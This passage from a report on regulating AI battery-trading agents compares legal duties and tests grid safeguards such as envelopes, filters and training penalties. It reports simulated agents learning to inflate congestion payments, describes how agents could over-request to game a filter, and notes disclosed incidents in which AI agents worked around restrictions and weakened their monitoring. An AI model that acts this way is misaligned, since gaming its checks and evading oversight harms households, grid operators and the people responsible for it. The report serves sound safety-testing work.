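| Duty | Household | Software provider | Platform | Aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and limit trading software, notify regulators and keep records (REMIT) | Not for solar sales to neighbours; unclear for batteries | No, unless it trades | Only if it places orders itself | Yes, in wholesale markets |
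| Report algorithm codes from October 2027 (REMIT) | Not for solar sales to neighbours | No, unless it trades | Yes, if it is an organised marketplace | Yes, through the marketplace |
| Avoid manipulation (US federal rule) | Only in connection with wholesale trades | Only if it takes part knowingly or recklessly | Same as the provider | Yes, in wholesale markets |
| Give accurate information (US federal rule) | Rarely | No, unless it sells power | No, unless it sells power | Yes, if it sells at market-based rates |
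| Meet high-risk duties from December 2027 (EU AI Act) | No, for private use | Only if its AI is a safety component | Only if it provides or uses such AI | Only if it provides or uses such AI |
| Follow AI guidance (Ofgem) | No duty | Voluntary | Voluntary, but existing law still applies | Voluntary, but existing law still applies |

The table lists almost no firm duties for the software provider, although the provider may be the only party that knows how the agent works. Households have few duties as long as they trade locally. The aggregator has the most, so a company can avoid many duties by selling software to households that do their own trading.

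### Small traders and the company behind them

There is a good case for exempting households. A household that sells 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year to neighbours at 15 cents each, instead of taking a feed-in tariff of 11 cents, gains $80, which is less than an hour of legal advice would cost. The household can't inspect its agent's code or run a meaningful test, so requiring it to do either would add paperwork but very little safety. Regulators would also struggle with the number of registrations, since one town with 21,000 trading homes would double the EU's register.

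The exemption is based on the assumption that a small trader can do little harm. That is reasonable for a household acting alone, but not for 60,000 households that together control 300 megawatts and whose batteries respond to the same program. In the Australian study, withholding varied with the software supplier.

Regulating the provider would put the duty on the party able to meet it. The provider could use one set of tests for every customer and correct a fault in all their batteries with one update. Ofgem recommends that companies allocate AI risks in their contracts with suppliers, but a household can only accept the supplier's terms or go without the software.

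Providers have reasonable objections. Owners choose settings that affect how a battery bids, and an owner who can blame the provider may stop paying attention. Large providers can bear fixed compliance costs more easily, so strict rules could leave fewer programs in the market and worsen the problem of shared software. Free software that a household downloads and changes may have no obvious provider. A threshold based on the total battery capacity that one provider's software controls would partly address these objections, because a start-up with 200 customers would stay exempt.

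REMIT has no such threshold for software. If 60,000 households rent the same agent and use it only to sell solar power to their neighbours, Article 5a does not require anyone to test it.

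## Tests of safeguards for trading agents

Engineers have tested four ways to keep trading agents within a feeder's limits. A market can block trades that would break a voltage or line limit, or the distribution operator can give each home an operating envelope before bidding starts. A filter can replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Developers can also penalise an agent for violations during training. Most of the tests are simulations. The best field evidence comes from Project EDGE, an Australian trial in which aggregators controlled customers' devices and neighbours did not trade with each other.

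### Three homes behind one transformer

Suppose three homes share a transformer rated for 12 kilowatts, and each home may export up to 5 kilowatts. Each home's agent checks only its own limit. If all three export 5 kilowatts at once, the transformer carries 15 kilowatts, a quarter more than its rating, even though no agent has broken a rule.

If all three homes have the same limit, it must be 12 / 3 = 4 kilowatts to be safe whatever the neighbours do. This protects the transformer but wastes capacity when the homes' needs differ. If one home has nothing to sell, the other two can export only 8 kilowatts between them, although 10 would be safe. The operator could instead set limits of 5, 5 and 2 kilowatts, but only if it knows beforehand which home needs least.

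Local trade complicates this. If a fourth home behind the same transformer buys 3 kilowatts from the others to charge a car, three exports of 5 kilowatts send only 12 kilowatts through the transformer. A market that checks total flows could allow all three exports, while limits of 4 kilowatts per home would block part of a harmless local sale. But if the car stops charging early, the transformer overloads under the total-flow check and stays within its capacity under the 4-kilowatt limits.

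### Checking trades against the grid

In *A Physics Informed Learning-Augmented Framework for Grid-Aware P2P Energy Trading*, Devangi, Singhal and Bansal (2026) simulated a year of hourly trading on a test network with 69 connection points. The traders were four microgrids, each with solar panels, a battery, a diesel generator and customers. They adjusted their trades until supply matched demand. In one version, the distribution operator then corrected any result the network could not carry.

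| Method | Energy traded (MWh) | Hours with a violation | Traders' total gain (million rupees) | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grid check | 701 | 1,942 | 1.61 | 197 |
| Operator corrects trades | 368 | 0 | 1.03 | 1,106 |
| Traders predict the correction | 539 | 574 | 1.30 | 253 |
| Same, with violations penalised in training | 519 | 0 | 1.25 | 273 |

Without a check, trading broke the network's limits in 22% of hours. In the worst hour of a sample day, the voltage was out of range by 3.5% of its nominal value, or about 4 volts on a 120-volt supply. The operator's corrections prevented every violation but cut trade by 47%.

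That figure overstates the price of safety. The last method in the table allowed 151 megawatt-hours more trade than the operator did, also without a violation, so the operator must have blocked some trade that the network could have carried. A likely reason is that the operator's calculation had two goals. It minimised

c × (line losses) + λ × (sum of squared changes to the trades)

where c and λ are the weights on each goal. With any weight on losses, the operator may trim a trade that is already safe.

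In the last two methods, a neural network learned from simulated cases how the operator would respond, and the microgrids used its predictions to adjust their trades before submitting them. A version trained only to imitate the operator closely matched the operator's decisions, but its small errors led to violations in 574 hours. Penalising violations during training reduced that number to zero. Both versions rely on the grid's layout staying the same, so Devangi and colleagues keep the operator as a backstop for events such as a line failure.

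Refusing a trade protects the grid only if it also stops the device from carrying out the trade. In *PowerMarketJax*, a simulation of 1,200 households by Pan and colleagues, each household sets its battery's power before the auction. The auction determines only who pays whom, and a seller without a buyer still exports its electricity at the lower tariff. Adding a grid check to that auction would therefore change households' bills without removing the overload.

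Trading agents can also exploit a working grid check to earn income. In a separate *PowerMarketJax* experiment, a distribution operator paid battery aggregators to relieve congestion on a simulated Swiss feeder with 129 connection points, using an auction that respected voltage and line limits. The aggregators' agents learned to plan extra charging across the congested line, which increased the relief the operator had to buy. With one learning method and 24 aggregators, the operator bought relief in 18.7% of hours, up from 5.0%. With 34 aggregators, the share rose from 4.9% to 15.4%.

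The paper mill inflated its baseline in a similar way, but here software learned to do so from its own profits. When Pan and colleagues added a monitor that excluded the extra charging from the baseline, most of the effect disappeared.

### Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one

A filter takes the actions that agents request and makes the smallest change that brings them within the limits. For the three homes, with requests a₁, a₂ and a₃, it finds the exports x₁, x₂ and x₃ that minimise

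(x₁ − a₁)² + (x₂ − a₂)² + (x₃ − a₃)²

while keeping each export between 0 and 5 kilowatts and the total at or below 12.

If the homes request 5, 5 and 3 kilowatts, the total exceeds the transformer's 12-kilowatt capacity by 1 kilowatt. The filter cuts each request by a third of a kilowatt, to 4.67, 4.67 and 2.67, which uses the full capacity. Equal envelopes of 4 kilowatts would have allowed 4, 4 and 3, or 11 in total. The filter needs all three requests at once to do this. A filter in each home that checked only that home's own limit would approve a 5-kilowatt request even when the combined requests exceeded the transformer's capacity.

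Agents can also exploit the rule by requesting more than they want to export. If all three homes want to export 4.5 kilowatts and request that amount, each gets 4. If one requests 5 instead, it gets 4.33 and the others get 3.83. A learning agent could easily discover this. The transformer would still be safe, but the honest households would lose sales.

Envelopes based on what households ask for have a similar weakness. Mishra, Hota and colleagues (2026), in *Prosumer-Centric Flexible Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Low-Voltage Distribution Networks*, note that existing methods often require households to report their planned exchange and then set limits that rarely exceed it. A household whose plans change has no room to adjust. They propose more flexible envelopes that give up some efficiency to provide that room. They tested these on a modified model of an Australian low-voltage network.

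Of the safeguards tested, the operator's correction in the microgrid study is the most similar to this filter, and would be identical to it if line losses were given no weight. Its computing time works out to about 7.6 seconds per hour of trading, which is fast enough for four microgrids in a 15-minute market. But the study only calculated the corrected trades, and did not test whether a real battery would receive the corrected command in time and carry it out.

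### Operating envelopes in the field

Envelopes need less communication during trading than a shared filter, because the operator calculates them beforehand and each agent then only has to stay within its own range. *An Electricity Market with Reactive Power Trading* (Salehi, Ratnam and colleagues, 2026) combines envelopes with a market in which neighbours also trade reactive power, to improve the voltage along the feeder. In the earlier voltage example, a household that exported 3 kilowatts raised its voltage to 126.4 volts, above the limit of 126. If the line's reactance is also 0.1 ohm and the household absorbs 1 kilovar of reactive power, the same formula gives 125.6 volts, which is within the limit.

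Salehi and colleagues tested their design on a standard feeder model with 13 connection points, which provides little evidence of how real devices behave. Project EDGE is much more useful for that purpose. The market operator, AEMO, ran the trial with the distribution company AusNet and three active aggregators, according to its *Project EDGE Reports*.

Devices often exceeded their envelopes. AEMO's *Project EDGE Final Report* (2023) gives a breach rate of about 2.5% of one-minute intervals when the wholesale price was between $0 and $300 per megawatt-hour, and about 9% when it was above $1,000. When the network was constrained, which is when breaches were most likely to matter, the rate was 13% across all prices.

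The aggregators blamed changes in weather and household demand, lost communications and customers who overrode the controls. None of these obviously depends on the price, but homes probably export closer to their limits when the price is high, so a smaller change can push them over. Suppose a home has an export limit of 5 kilowatts and its kettle is using 2. At a high price, its battery discharges at 7 kilowatts to sell as much as it can. If the kettle switches off, the home exports 7 kilowatts until its controller reacts. If the battery had been supplying only the house, the home would have exported 2 kilowatts.

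AEMO nevertheless concludes that aggregators could operate within network limits with either of two bidding methods. That is a generous reading of the breach rates, although a home can exceed its envelope without overloading the network if its neighbours are below theirs. Some tests in the trial also used a price of $15,000 per megawatt-hour to reward exports above the limits, and at least one aggregator kept to its envelope during an extreme price.

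The trial's envelopes were unusually good. The University of Melbourne's *Making Operating Envelopes a Reality* describes the method as a "Gold Standard" that relied on full visibility of the low-voltage network and fully validated models. A distribution operator with fewer meters and older network maps should expect worse results. A second Australian trial, Project Converge, ran for two and a half years and let aggregators help shape the envelopes. ARENA reports that congestion was lower with these envelopes than with ordinary ones.

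### Why penalties in training give no guarantee

A developer can subtract a penalty from an agent's reward each time it breaks a limit, but the agent may still break the limit if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose that selling now earns 25 cents more than waiting but has a 5% chance of overloading the transformer. A $2 penalty for an overload lowers the expected reward from selling by 10 cents, so the agent learns to sell. A $10 penalty lowers it by 50 cents, which should teach the agent to wait, provided it encountered enough overloads in training to learn the odds.

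In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested penalties on several simulated grids. The largest contrast was in a test where one agent ran 54 generators on a high-voltage network with 118 connection points. The penalties were adaptive, rising during training for as long as violations continued.

| Method | Cost per day (£ million) | Overloads, normal conditions | Line ratings cut by 15% | Demand up by 15% |
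|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on cost alone | 1.58 | 36% | 49% | 41% |
| Cheapest generators first | 2.89 | 12% | 34% | 17% |
| Trained with adaptive penalties | 3.50 | 6% | 16% | 9% |
| All generators on | 4.34 | 3% | 5% | 8% |

The overload columns show the share of half-hour steps in which a line was overloaded, and the costs are for normal conditions. Penalties made the agent much safer and more than doubled the cost. They also eliminated shortages of reserve power, which occurred in 7% of steps when the agent was trained on cost alone. But the agent still overloaded lines in every scenario, and did so more often than the crude rule of keeping every generator on.

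Another of the simulations is more like a neighbourhood. It had 12 separately controlled devices (batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads) on a distribution network with 141 connection points. Under normal conditions, there were no voltage violations or almost none. The researchers then narrowed the permitted voltage range from 6% either side of nominal to 4%. The trained agents had no information about the new limit, so they behaved as before, and the voltage was out of range in 4.9 of the day's 48 half-hours. Doubling the penalty in training made no difference. With adaptive penalties, the voltage was out of range in 7.9 half-hours, not far below the 8.7 with no control.

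Pan and colleagues found adaptive penalties disappointing on a smaller network too. They suggest that once violations become rare in training, the agent has few examples left to learn from. Their 12 agents shared a single goal, which was to reduce losses on the network. An agent that works only for its owner's profit would have less reason to help reduce those losses.

Language models can improve this kind of training without making it safe. In *LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lou, Jin and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 homes and businesses on a network with 141 connection points. For each trader, a language model wrote a program to calculate good strategies, which the distribution operator checked against the network's limits. Learning agents then trained to imitate these strategies, with a penalty for voltage violations.

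The resulting agents had the lowest costs and smallest voltage violations of the six learning methods compared. Their average cost was 4,841 yuan, against 6,586 for a standard method, and their violations were 71% lower. Some violations remained. Their reported size appears to be an average, equal to about 0.13 volts on a 120-volt supply, which does not rule out serious cases. An excess of 13 volts for 1% of the time would give the same average as a constant, harmless excess of 0.13 volts.

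The operator's check covered the strategies that Lou and colleagues' agents imitated. In live operation, the agents make decisions without a language model or a check by the operator. They also need retraining after a major change to the network.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents had worked around restrictions or weakened the monitoring meant to control them. Although none of these incidents involved electricity trading, they are a good reason to enforce power limits outside the agent, because a bidding agent built on a similar model might work around a limit in its instructions to make a sale.

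### When the safeguard itself fails

An outside controller can only enforce the limit it receives, and that limit may be wrong. Suppose the distribution operator's records wrongly place one of the three homes behind a different transformer. The operator thinks only two homes share the first transformer's 12 kilowatts of capacity, so it allows each of them 5. It also allows the third home 5, because the other transformer has spare capacity. All three homes stay within their limits, but the transformer they share carries 15 kilowatts, which is 3 more than its capacity.

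*Allocation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Radial Distribution Networks* (2026) shows that envelopes change significantly with the equations the operator uses to model power flow. They also depend on whether voltage or line capacity is the tighter limit. An operator who uses a simplified model therefore needs to leave a margin for the model's error, even when the records are correct.

False meter data can do the same damage as a bad map. If one home exports 5 kilowatts but its meter reports 2, the operator may think that the other two can safely export 5 each. The reported total would then be 12 kilowatts when the real total is 15. A separate meter on the transformer would reveal the 3-kilowatt difference, which is normally far too large to be explained by losses on one street.

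Project EDGE tested how aggregators handle lost communications. In one test, aggregators received no new envelopes for 48 hours and were supposed to fall back to a preset default limit. In another, an aggregator lost contact with some or all of its devices and had to keep its market offers within the default limits. Aggregators did not always comply in either test. Many fleets relied on the public internet with no backup connection. AEMO recommends extra equipment that detects a lost connection and applies the default automatically, and backup controls that would not fail for the same reason as the main ones.

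The default also has to be safe. If the three homes fall back to their old fixed limit of 5 kilowatts, a lost connection causes the overload the envelopes were meant to prevent. A default of zero protects the transformer, but it could harm the wider grid if a large fleet lost its connection at once. If sixty thousand batteries each stopped exporting 5 kilowatts, the grid would instantly lose 300 megawatts, more than it lost from the steam turbine that set off the next wave of disconnections in Britain in 2019. AEMO suggests that devices reduce their exports at an agreed rate. Spread over ten minutes, the same loss would be 30 megawatts a minute.

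### What an independent test should include

European law requires some traders to test their software but does not say how to test its effect on a local grid. These studies suggest what a tester independent of the supplier should try before an agent controls real batteries:

| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies | Runs hundreds of agents on one feeder with the same prices | Total flow breaks a limit, even if every home obeys its own |
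| Changed grid | Cuts line ratings, narrows the voltage range and moves a home to another transformer | The agents carry on as before and nothing stops them |
| Partial limit | Allows 70% of the power that the agent wants to sell | The device delivers everything or nothing |
| Extreme price | Offers a very high price for exports beyond the limit | Breaches become more frequent |
| Lost connection | Cuts off one home, then the whole fleet, for 48 hours | Devices ignore the default, or all change output at once |
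| False data | Reports 2 kilowatts when a home exports 5 | No other measurement reveals the difference |
| Hostile agent | Replaces the agent with software that tries to exceed the limit | An unsafe command reaches the battery |

A partial limit, such as 4 kilowatts on a 5-kilowatt battery, can be hard to follow. When AEMO told the three aggregators in Project EDGE to deliver 70% of what they had offered, all three complied less often than when it asked for the full amount. One had built its system around four modes, each tied to a price level, and could not easily produce an amount in between.

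The tester should run the agents with the safeguards on and again, in simulation, with them off. If a filter blocks thousands of unsafe requests a day, the street depends entirely on it, and testers would miss this if they saw only a result of zero violations. The runs should also be long enough for agents to learn how to profit from the safeguards, as the aggregators did on the Swiss feeder.

A test that finds no violations is weak evidence of safety unless it covers many intervals. If a test of n independent intervals finds no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The microgrid study's year without violations (8,760 hours) is therefore compatible with about three hours with violations a year. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 intervals without a violation, or more than ten months in a market with 15-minute intervals.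 In practice it takes longer, because neighbouring intervals share the same weather and so are not independent. Simulation can supply that many intervals quickly, but the tests of lost connections and hostile agents need the actual battery, meter and controller.

An update to the agent can make all these results out of date. A supplier that retrains its agent every month would need to run a fast version of the simulated tests on each release, and repeat the tests in full whenever it changes the controller or the default limit. Releasing the update to a few homes on each feeder first would limit the damage from anything the tests had missed.
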